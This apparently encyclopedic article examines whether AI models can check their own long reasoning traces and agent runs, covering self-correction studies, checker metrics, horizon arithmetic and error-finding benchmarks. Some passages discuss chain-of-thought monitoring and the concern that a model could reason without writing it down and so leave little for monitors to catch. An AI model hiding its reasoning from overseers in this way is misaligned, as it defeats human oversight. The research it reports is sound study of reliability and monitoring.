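# Whether AI models can check their own long computations in time

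## What it means for a model to inspect its own computation

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A few years ago, a model typically answered a question in a few paragraphs. By late 2026, it may work on one task for an hour, writing thousands of steps of reasoning before it answers, or acting as an agent, which means using tools to open files, run code and send messages. Few people have time to read all of that, so users often ask the model to check its own work. The way the model computes determines what it can look at during the check, which limits what the check can achieve.

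### How a model generates and rereads text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, the network takes in all the text so far and passes it through a stack of layers, usually dozens of them, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. The numbers at a given token and layer are the hidden state at that point. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software around the network picks one token and adds it to the end of the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. An answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand runs of the network.

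A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can compute in a single pass. If a calculation needs more steps, the model has to write intermediate results into the text and read them in later passes. This is a large part of why models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before answering.

In the standard design, everything that carries over from one pass to the next is either text or can be recomputed from it. The software keeps some earlier internal results in memory to save time, and later passes use them, but a fresh copy of the model given the same transcript would produce the same numbers, apart from rounding differences. A model that reviews its work is therefore processing a transcript that contains its own earlier sentences alongside the user's instructions and tool output, and nothing in the procedure marks those earlier sentences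 as doubtful.

The transcript also cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. When a long run fills the window, the software typically drops the oldest material or replaces it with a summary. The model can then no longer read what was dropped or left out of the summary, unless a copy survives in a file it can open.

### The trace, the hidden states and the world

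Suppose an agent closes a company's monthly accounts in 200 steps. At step 3, it opens an invoice for $48,200 but records the amount as $84,200. The wrong figure goes into a cash forecast at step 40, the agent pays the supplier at step 120, and it files its report at step 200.

People and other models can read the written trace and look for the slip there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, describes this readability as an unusual opportunity for oversight, but warns that it may be fragile and that some misbehaviour will still be missed. The trace alone is not much help with the invoice, because "Total: $84,200" looks like an ordinary line and every later sum follows from it correctly. A checker can find the mistake only by comparing that line with the invoice, so the invoice must still be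 in the context window or the agent must open it again.

A trace can also omit work that the network did. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff ask how long a task models can complete with no chain of thought. They worry that a model able to do a lot of reasoning without writing it down could plan something dangerous and leave little evidence for a monitor that reads text.

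The part of the computation that the model doesn't write out is in its hidden states, which are long lists of numbers. To read them, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that detects one property, such as whether an answer is wrong. A probe might show, for example, that the hidden states at step 3 represented two competing readings of the digits. The hidden states shape the model's next tokens, but the model may not be able to report on them. Researchers have tested this by, for instance, planting a known pattern in the hidden states and asking the model whether it detects one, a method called concept injection.

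Results in the world, such as a failed software test, a supplier's statement, or a bank balance that is $36,000 short, are strong evidence because they do not depend on what the model wrote. But they tend to come late, as with the bank balance, which is wrong only after step 120.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that saw only the agent's actions, and longer traces were typically easier to monitor. But those monitors were looking for misbehaviour, and an honest misreading probably leaves fewer signs in a trace than a plan to cheat.

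### How a run gets out of hand

The simplest way for a long run to go wrong is one bad input, like the misread invoice, followed by dozens of correct operations that build on it. Errors can also make new errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers. On each turn, the models had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the chat history so that a chosen share of its totals were wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models still showed this effect, but models that reason in writing before each answer did not.

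Reasoning can also continue without making progress. An agent may retry a failing command with small variations, or a model may derive the same result again after expressing doubt about it. None of these steps has to be false, so a checker that grades steps one at a time could pass them all and miss the fault, which is visible only across steps. Meanwhile the run uses up the context window, time and money. For scale, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports measurements by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in which Claude Fable 5.2, among the strongest public models of late 2026, averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task.

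The third danger is an action that is impossible or difficult to undo, such as making a payment, sending an email or deleting the only copy of a database. The agent has to catch any error before it takes such an action. If it flags the invoice at step 4, it only has to reread one document. At step 119, it has to redo everything since step 40 that used the figure. By step 121, the money is in someone else's account, and the agent can only ask for it back, however accurate its check is.

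A useful check has to be both accurate and early, but an experiment can easily measure accuracy without measuring timing. If researchers give a checker the record of a finished computation and count the errors it finds, a flag that would have come at step 4 gets the same score as one that would have come at step 121.

### Five kinds of checking

The literature uses "self-correction" loosely, and it helps to keep five activities apart.

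Critique means reading finished or partly finished work to find errors, whoever produced it. If a model is given the invoice and the first 150 steps of the accounts run, a good critique would identify the error at step 3. Self-verification requires the model only to judge whether its own work is correct, so it could answer "the forecast is wrong" without saying where the error is. Self-correction requires the model to find the misread figure, replace it and redo whatever depended on it. In self-monitoring, the model checks its own run while the run continues, so it has to raise the alarm before step 120, probably without a person prompting it at the right moment.

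Introspection is harder to define. It is a report about internal processing that depends on that processing and not only on the visible text. Suppose the agent writes that it was unsure of the first digit. This is introspection if the network's uncertain state at step 3 caused the agent to write it. If the agent instead looked at the blurry scan again and inferred that it had probably been unsure, it could write the same sentence without introspecting, as could any outsider with the same scan.

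### Measuring a checker

Suppose that 10 of the 200 steps contain an error of their own. A checker flags 27 steps, of which 8 contain such an error and 19 are fine. Its catch rate, which most papers call recall, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its false alarm rate is 19 out of the 190 correct steps, or 10%. Its precision, the share of flags that point to a real error, is only 8 out of 27, or about 30%. Precision is low because correct steps are so much more common than wrong ones that even a modest false alarm rate produces more false alarms than real catches.

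F1 combines precision and catch rate in one number, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

For this checker it comes to 0.43. Compare it with a checker that rejects every step it sees, and one that never rejects anything:

| Checker | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
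| Flags 27 steps, 8 of them rightly | 80% | 10% | 30% | 0.43 |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | 5% | 0.10 |
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | undefined | 0 |

A checker that rejects everything catches every error but is useless, because its output is the same whether the work is right or wrong. A catch rate therefore means very little without a false alarm rate. F1 can also mislead. If half the cases in a test set are wrong, rejecting everything gives a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.67, which looks passable. Some benchmarks avoid this problem by using the name F1 for a different average, which combines the catch rate with the share of correct work the checker accepts and gives a score of zero for rejecting everything.

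Many checkers, especially probes, produce a suspicion score instead of a yes or no. The usual measure for these is AUROC, the chance that a random wrong case gets a higher score than a random right one. If two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does assigning every case the same score. AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but a checker with a high AUROC can still have poor precision when errors are rare. None of these measures includes the delay between an error and its flag, so researchers have to report that separately.

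### From failed self-review to day-long tasks

In 2023 the evidence on self-checking was discouraging. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside feedback. Each model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. When the researchers used the true answers to decide which responses the model should revise, GPT-4 rose to 97.5%. They concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. GPT-4 was tested on a sample of 200 questions and started with 191 right and 9 wrong, so a reviewer that changed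 one right answer in twenty to a wrong one would roughly break even at best, even if it corrected all nine mistakes. The size of the drop also depended on the prompt. When asked only to verify its answer and explain, GPT-4-Turbo slipped from 91.5% to 91.0% over two rounds. None of the prompts they tried improved accuracy.

Reasoning models came after the 2023 result, starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes long traces and training strengthens whatever led to correct final answers. Those traces often contain passages that go back and try a step again, so the 2023 result may not apply to current models. Reasoning models do much better even on mechanical work. In the adding task of Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps in one go without a trace, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 completed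 over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100.

The usual measure of how well models do realistic work is the time horizon, from the evaluation non-profit METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an agent is expected to complete half the time. (Horizon length, which counts steps, is a different measure.) In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. A year later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's tasks were becoming too easy to separate the best models. METR has since added longer tasks, on which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put public models at up to 27 hours in November,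 with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. In an outside reanalysis of METR's data, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation, but that a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

A 27-hour horizon means that an agent fails about half its attempts at tasks that would take a person 27 hours. The agent's own running time is usually shorter, as METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The failures are not spread evenly across tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. When a model fails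 a task every time, running it again and comparing the answers may not expose the error.

The tasks behind the 27-hour figure also have answers that a program can check. METR tried some tasks that require judgement too. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent that must decide at step 119 whether its own figures are sound, with no answer key, may face a task closer to these than to the ones a program can check.

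## What arithmetic predicts about checking long tasks

Elementary probability shows how good a checker has to be to keep up with a long task. The calculation depends on assumptions that real agents break, but it still shows which quantities matter most.

### Horizon length with and without a check

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p. Assume that p is the same at every step, that an error at one step does not change the odds at the next, and that the model never repairs anything. The chance of getting n steps right in a row is then pⁿ. The horizon length at success rate s is the number of steps at which this chance has fallen to s. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms gives the formula of Sinha and colleagues:

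H = ln(s) / ln(p)

At p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, H is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. When p is close to 1, H at 50% success is roughly 0.693 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Small gains in step accuracy can therefore make much longer tasks possible even if they barely change scores on short tests.

Now add a checker that looks at each step as soon as the model finishes it, catches a share c of the errors, repairs those perfectly and never raises a false alarm. The error rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c), and the horizon becomes

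H = ln(s) / ln(1 − (1 − p)(1 − c))

The figures for checked runs in this table, and the worked examples after it, are the author's own calculations unless a source is named.

| Checking, at p = 0.99 | Error rate per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | 69 | 11 |
| Catches 50% | 0.5% | 139 | 22 |
| Catches 90% | 0.1% | 693 | 106 |
| Catches 90% for 100 steps, then 50% | 0.1%, then 0.5% | 219 | 102 |

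The horizon depends on the share of errors that the checker misses. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 95% doubles the horizon, as does going from no checker to one that catches half of the errors, because each change halves the share missed.

The last row matters most for long runs. If researchers tested the checker in that row only on records of up to 100 steps, they would measure a catch rate of 90% and predict a horizon of 693 steps, more than three times the true figure.

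A step checker also gets only one good chance to catch each error. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a learning theory of such checkers, defines their task as judging whether the latest step follows from the problem and the earlier steps, assuming the earlier steps are correct. If the checker passes the misread invoice at step 3, it should also pass the sums that follow from it.

### One check at the end

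An unchecked run of 693 steps at p = 0.99 contains about seven errors on average and is free of errors about 0.1% of the time. A single check at the end has to find every error. If it finds each one with probability 90%, the run ends up correct about half the time, the same success rate as checking after every step. The rates are equal because the formula has no term for when the check happens, so it ignores the extra work of fixing an error caught late and the difficulty of searching 693 steps instead of reading one.

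The cost of redoing work is easy to add. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, consider an agent that checks its work every k steps and, if the check fails, goes back to the last point that passed. Their checker makes no mistakes, but it only passes or fails a whole stretch and does not say where the error is. With an error rate of ε per step and a check that costs as much as v steps, the expected cost of an n-step task is

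(n / k) × (k + v) × (1 − ε)^(−k)

The expected total work is the number of stretches between checks, multiplied by the work of attempting and checking one stretch, multiplied by the average number of attempts each stretch needs to pass. When errors are rare, the best interval between checks is roughly the square root of v/ε, where v is the work of one check, measured in steps, and ε is the error rate per step. For a task of 693 steps with a 1% error rate and a check that takes as much work as one step, checking after every step takes the equivalent of 1,400 steps. Checking every nine steps takes about 843. Checking only at the end takes about 735,000, because only one full run in about 1,060 passes.

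Zhao and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, where the model's error rate was about 4.9% per step. They forecast that 45% of unchecked chains would succeed, and 51 out of 100 did. When the agent checked every four steps and went back after a failed check, one chain in 100 failed, and the total work matched the forecast. A program did the checking, so the result supports the arithmetic of scheduling checks but doesn't show that a model could do the checking itself.

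Checking less often can make sense when steps are reliable. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models a person who confirms an agent's work on a 16-step image-editing task. If step accuracy is 70% or less, the best schedule is to confirm after nearly every step, while at 99% it is to confirm only once, at the end. Checking only at the end suits edits because the agent can redo them, but it doesn't suit payments.

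### False alarms and failed repairs

At a false alarm rate of 2% per step, a checker with c = 0.9 raises about 14 false alarms over a run of 693 steps and catches about six real errors. If a person reviews every flag, the false alarms cause about 14 needless interruptions. If the model tries to repair every step it flags, it may turn correct steps into wrong ones.

Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a formula for step accuracy that includes this damage:

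p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Here f is the false alarm rate, b is the share of false alarms that lead the model to damage a correct step, and r is the share of caught errors that the model repairs. With c = 0.9, f = 0.02 and perfect repair, the horizon falls from 693 steps to 233 if one in ten false alarms damages a correct step. If about 45% do, checking has no benefit. Failed repairs also shorten the horizon. With no false alarms, a model that repairs three quarters of the errors it catches has a horizon of 213 steps.

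Dastidar also measured these rates in a commercial business agent, Leni, on 397 spreadsheet tasks. The checker flagged eight spreadsheets, all of them wrong, and missed 32 other wrong ones. The agent repaired six of the eight. That gives a catch rate of 20% and a repair rate of 75%, with no false alarms observed. The rates are per task rather than per step, and the company was testing its own product, but the results show that a checker that flags few outputs can avoid false alarms and still miss most errors.

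The more accurate a model already is, the fewer right answers a review can spoil for each wrong answer it fixes without lowering accuracy overall. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, compares the share of wrong answers that a review fixes with the share of right answers that it spoils. If the model's starting accuracy is p, the first share must be at least p/(1 − p) times the second to break even. That multiplier is 3 at 75% accuracy, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. Reitich applies the same accounting to the 2023 self-correction experiment, in which GPT-4 had a net loss of eight correct answers after one round. The published totals don't show how many of its nine mistakes GPT-4 fixed. It could have fixed anywhere from none, which means it spoiled 8 right answers, to all nine, which means it spoiled 17.

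More rounds of review don't necessarily help. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) predicts that accuracy on a question moves towards a fixed level, which depends only on how often a round keeps a right answer and how often it fixes a wrong one. If each round keeps 99% of right answers and fixes 30% of wrong ones, that level is 96.8%, so a model that starts at 99% accuracy gets worse with every round.

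The model can avoid much of this damage if it throws away a flagged step and tries again, instead of editing it. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, prove that with unlimited retries, this kind of checking improves accuracy whenever the checker rejects wrong steps more often than right ones. Step accuracy becomes

p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

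With the same 90% catch rate and 2% false alarm rate, the horizon is 673 steps, close to the 693 steps for a checker with no false alarms. False alarms mainly add time, since 693 steps take about 714 attempts.

The theorem assumes that each retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. This is often too optimistic, because a failed attempt is evidence that the step is hard for the model. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The actual figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

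Retrying is also risky when steps have effects outside the transcript. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review and empirical study, cites cases in which agents restored to an earlier point repeated actions they had already taken, including payments. In the recovery benchmarks it covers, half or more of naive retries produced duplicate effects. An agent that spots the misread invoice at step 121 and goes back to step 3 could pay the supplier twice. To learn how often repairs fail like this, researchers have to follow agents through the repair and its consequences, not just test whether the model can find the error.

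### Checkers that miss the same errors

A second checker helps less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose each catches 80% of errors. If they miss errors independently, 20% of 20%, or 4%, of errors get past both. If the second misses three quarters of the errors that get past the first, that share rises to 15%. At p = 0.99, the horizon is 347 steps with one checker, 1,733 with two independent ones and 462 with two that overlap this much.

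Language-model judges often accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar finds that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, are accepted by at least six out of eight judges. If eight judges erred independently and each accepted wrong answers half the time, only about 14% of wrong answers would be accepted by six or more. A majority vote can even be worse than a single judge if it raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. Iyengar finds that the judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

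Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Decades ago, Knight and Leveson found that programs written by separate teams failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), two 2026 replications with coding agents also found substantial shared failures.

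Even so, checking with a different model can help. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found that one review by the same model and one by a different model together caught 56.7% of planted errors, more than two reviews by the same model. The comparison was retrospective, and the reported pairing was among the better ones available. Results from Dastidar's spreadsheet agent suggest the same, but more weakly. The agent rescued six tasks with its usual checker and two when the model that wrote the spreadsheet also checked it, but this was a single run and the usual checker had special training.

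*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends that approval rules count independent sources of evidence instead of votes. For the invoice, a supplier's statement would be worth more than five further readings of the transcript. To measure the value of an extra checker, researchers need to run it on the same errors as the others and report which errors they all missed, because separate catch rates don't show how often the checkers miss the same errors.

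### Do the error rate and the catch rate stay constant?

A constant error rate had some early support. Ord (2025) suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR's results fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a person. Ord later withdrew the suggestion in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that the failure rate probably falls during a task.

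However, a falling rate could result from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose the error rate per step is 0.5% on half the tasks and 5% on the other half, and one error ends a run. At the first step, 2.75% of runs fail. After 100 steps, nearly all the runs on hard tasks have failed, so the surviving runs fail at about 0.54% per step, even though no individual run has become more reliable.

Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a typical curve of success against task length can fit a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during each task. Repeating each task helps to distinguish these cases, because it shows how much of the failure comes from particular tasks being hard. In METR's data, this method finds no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For five frontier models in an older release of the data, it suggests a rising rate, but the result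 could also mean that human working time is a poor measure of difficulty. In the newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Researchers would have to observe the same task at several lengths to settle the question.

Studies of individual steps also disagree. The self-conditioning result of Sinha and colleagues implies that p falls after an error, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* rates the wider evidence for this as moderate. But *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes from data in three domains that agents do not make more mistakes on long tasks than on short ones, and that they fail because they rarely catch and reverse an early mistake. If that is right, a constant p is a reasonable approximation and c accounts for most of the difficulty.

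*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls the assumption that errors are independent a useful null model, not an established law, and suggests that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly wrong. If errors cluster this way, 693-step runs could average seven errors each even though far more than 0.1% of them had none. Catching the first error would then be especially valuable, since it might prevent many of the others.

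The catch rate may also change, with model strength as well as length. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer errors but that those errors are harder for them to correct. In its sample, calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of DeepSeek's, which more often came from setting up the problem wrongly. The evidence comes from a few older models, but the effect could be large. If p rose from 0.99 to 0.999 and c stayed at 0.9, the horizon would grow from 693 steps to about 6,930. If c fell to 0.5 at the same time, the horizon would reach only 1,386. Testing checkers on records of different lengths, with errors at known positions, would show how c changes with length.

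### Is checking easier than doing?

Self-checking looks promising partly because recognising a solution is often easier than finding one. In computer science, this intuition motivates the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most experts think the answer is no.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a language model can learn to verify answers without learning to generate them. Its experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such a route can be very hard to find, but checking a proposed one only requires following its links. Models trained to judge routes accurately distinguished right from wrong, but could not produce a single correct route.

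Many steps in an agent's work don't have this structure. To check a factual answer, a model may have to rely on the same memory that produced it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews research comparing how well models generate and verify answers. It cites a test on factual questions in which the model Qwen-2 showed no advantage at verifying, and other cases in which models seemed better at generating.

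Yu and colleagues trained very small models to solve Sudoku puzzles and multiply large numbers while checking each step. Letting a model return to earlier steps after repeated rejections helped further in Sudoku but not in multiplication. A wrong Sudoku entry can visibly break a rule, but detecting a wrong intermediate product requires recalculating it. After further training with reinforcement learning, the multiplication models rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones, so they weren't better checkers overall.

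Checking a running total is more like checking a multiplication than checking a Sudoku solution, because it means redoing the arithmetic. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their previous total before each addition, Google's Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner, and their accuracy then fell sharply. Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

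## Benchmark studies of error-finding in long records

Researchers can measure how a checker's catch rate changes with record length by giving it records that contain known errors. In most of the studies below, models made the errors naturally while working, and people marked the errors in the finished records. The checker then gets the same records without the marks. Because the run is already over, these tests measure accuracy much better than timing.

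### DeltaBench

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, built the benchmark DeltaBench from 1,236 reasoning traces by three early reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Nearly half the traces are about maths, and the rest cover programming, science and general reasoning. They average 4,418 tokens and the longest has 13,246, so they are short compared with many agent runs. Labelling every step would have taken too long, so GPT-4 grouped the steps into about 16 sections per trace, each covering one sub-task. People with master's degrees or doctorates then marked which sections contained errors.

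The researchers asked ordinary language models to act as critics, reading a whole trace and listing every faulty section. They also tested process reward models, or PRMs, which are networks trained to score how likely each step of a solution is to be right. Developers use these scores to reward good steps during training or to choose the best of several solutions. In DeltaBench, a PRM flagged a section if the section's score was more than one standard deviation below the average.

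| Checker | Type | Catch rate | Precision | F1 (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Critic | 57.2% | 37.4% | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Critic | 49.9% | 35.4% | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 30.3% | 35.0% | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Critic | 29.2% | 32.7% | 28.4 |
| o1-preview | Critic | 27.9% | 30.6% | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 28.2% | 29.4% | 26.4 |

Each figure is an average over traces, so the F1 column is not exactly the harmonic mean of the two columns before it. GPT-4 Turbo, the best critic, missed over 40% of the faulty sections, and over 60% of the sections it flagged were not faulty. The reasoning models had no advantage, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored well below GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model that was much worse at solving hard problems.

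The critics also did worse on longer traces, with a high F1 on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and a clearly lower one on traces of 4,000 to 7,000. PRMs were steadier, which He and colleagues attribute to their scoring sections one after another instead of taking in the whole trace at once. But most PRMs had an F1 too low to drop much further. Two of the six had an F1 of around 3 or below, and even the best scored far below GPT-4 Turbo. The flagging rule may also have lowered their F1. If a PRM's section scores followed a bell curve, the rule would flag about 16% of sections however many were wrong.

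Some independent evidence supports judging a trace in pieces. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) describes ARES, a method that judges claims one at a time. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, ARES did better on DeltaBench than a prompt that judged the whole trace. The whole-trace prompt seemed to handle the long traces poorly. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, a simpler claim-by-claim method did slightly better than ARES.

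### Errors that leave no mark in the trace

Most models on DeltaBench were best at finding calculation errors and worst at finding strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36 on calculation errors and 23 on strategy errors.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) offers an explanation. Only 32.9% of the failed first attempts it examined contained a false equation that a checker could locate. In the rest, every equation was true. The two most common failures were a wrong plan carried out correctly and a misread question answered correctly. In one trace, the model multiplied 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, which the problem didn't call for, and then made no further mistakes. As with the misread invoice, a checker that only compares the trace with itself would find no error.

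Other errors are visible but don't matter. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that reached the right answer despite containing a reasoning error. In eight, the model repaired the error or made it while exploring an idea. In seven, the error was in a side remark, and in another seven, the conclusion held despite a numerical or algebraic slip. Only two traces lacked a valid argument for their answer. If a benchmark labels all of these as errors, a checker has to flag them to score well, even though a user might consider most of the flags false alarms.

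DeltaBench also tests self-critique. All three models that wrote the traces were worse at critiquing their own traces than the others', and DeepSeek-R1 had the largest gap, scoring 36% lower on its own. This fits later work on self-attribution bias, a tendency to judge one's own work too leniently. R1's gap could also arise because its errors are harder for any critic to find, since only 3.1% of them were calculation errors, compared with 17.9% for QwQ. But that alone wouldn't explain why QwQ also did worse on its own traces, which should have been relatively easy to critique.

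The traces also contain the models' own attempts at checking. Annotators marked the passages of reflection, in which a model goes back over its work, and judged 67.8% of them useless. A reflection counted as effective only if it led to the right answer, so one that found a real mistake but didn't lead the model to the answer would count as useless. (Later observational studies have looked at reflection more closely.)

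### Results from newer models

The newest critic models tested in DeltaBench date from January 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Most of the evidence on newer models comes from other benchmarks, often with harder material, so the scores are not directly comparable.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) tested step-by-step checking on open-ended problems in frontier mathematics. GPT-5 was the strongest overall. Several other models came close to the leaders at judging whether each step was correct but lagged at identifying the first error. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro located the first error more accurately when they labelled every step, and the researchers took the first step marked incorrect, than when they were asked for the first error directly. The researchers suspect that labelling each step makes a model inspect it more closely.

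Even strong 2026 models accept many invalid proofs and reject many valid ones. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 on a very high reasoning setting accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones, almost always because it was too strict. A smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones. Which model is the better checker depends on whether a missed error does more harm than a false alarm.

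Prompts account for part of the difference between models. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that smaller models came within about 10% of frontier models in balanced accuracy, which is the average of a checker's accuracy on valid proofs and on invalid ones. Combining several prompts brought Qwen3.5-35B level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A low score may therefore reflect poor prompts rather than a lack of ability.

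### Finding the step that ruined an agent's run

Agent trajectories are usually longer than reasoning traces and also contain tool output. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) had models label each step in the trajectories of tool-using agents. On the longest quarter of trajectories, the models were 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points less accurate at labelling steps and 10.8 to 21.7 points less accurate at locating the first error. Gemini's accuracy dropped substantially when it answered without a reasoning trace but stayed fairly stable when it reasoned first. The models tended to miss repeated attempts at a failed action and small factual errors in long text.

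Other agent benchmarks use only failed runs, and the model must identify a single step, the earliest error responsible for the failure. In the accounts example, this is step 3, not the payment at step 120.

Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, gave this task to seven models. On customer-service runs averaging 29 steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro named the exact step 52.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 45.3% of the time. On software engineering runs averaging 120 steps, both scored 17.4%. When the researchers grouped runs from several benchmarks by length, the accuracy of existing methods fell from 35–50% on the shortest runs to below 15% on the longest.

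The researchers' own method, TrajDebug, stayed above 20% on the longest runs. It examines each step with the surrounding text in detail and the more distant history in summary. It requires quoted evidence for every suspected error and tracks whether the agent later repaired it. When the researchers replaced the summaries with the cruder truncation used in the direct prompts, TrajDebug's accuracy fell from 52.8% to 20.0% on customer service and from 24.4% to 15.1% on software engineering. Directly prompted models may therefore have done worse on longer runs partly because truncation had removed evidence from their prompts.

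*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs from five sources, with a median length of 145 steps. In half of them, the agent continued for at least 48 steps after the error that caused the failure. At step 73 of one travel-planning run, the agent recorded a nightly hotel price as the total for two nights. A later check corrected a separate mistake in the food and activity budget but left the hotel figure unchanged.

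The best of five existing methods found the exact step in 13.2% of runs using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while the researchers' own method, RCTA, found it in 24.1%. RCTA summarises the run in segments, retrieves the original text of suspicious steps, and checks whether each error was already present in an earlier instruction. The table gives results by length for RCTA and two simpler methods.

| Steps in the run | Runs | Whole run in one prompt | Step-by-step reading | RCTA |
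| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10–63 | 290 | 21.4% | 13.4% | 34.8% |
| 64–129 | 211 | 6.2% | 3.3% | 18.5% |
| 130–172 | 212 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 21.2% |
| 173–220 | 215 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 18.6% |
| 221–728 | 212 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 23.6% |

When the whole run is in one prompt, accuracy falls to nearly zero beyond about 130 steps. RCTA loses much of its accuracy between the first two groups but does not decline steadily after that.

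Using a stronger model improved accuracy, but by less than using RCTA did. On a subset of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol found the exact step 17.0% of the time from one prompt and 30.0% of the time with RCTA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 7.5% and 27.0%.

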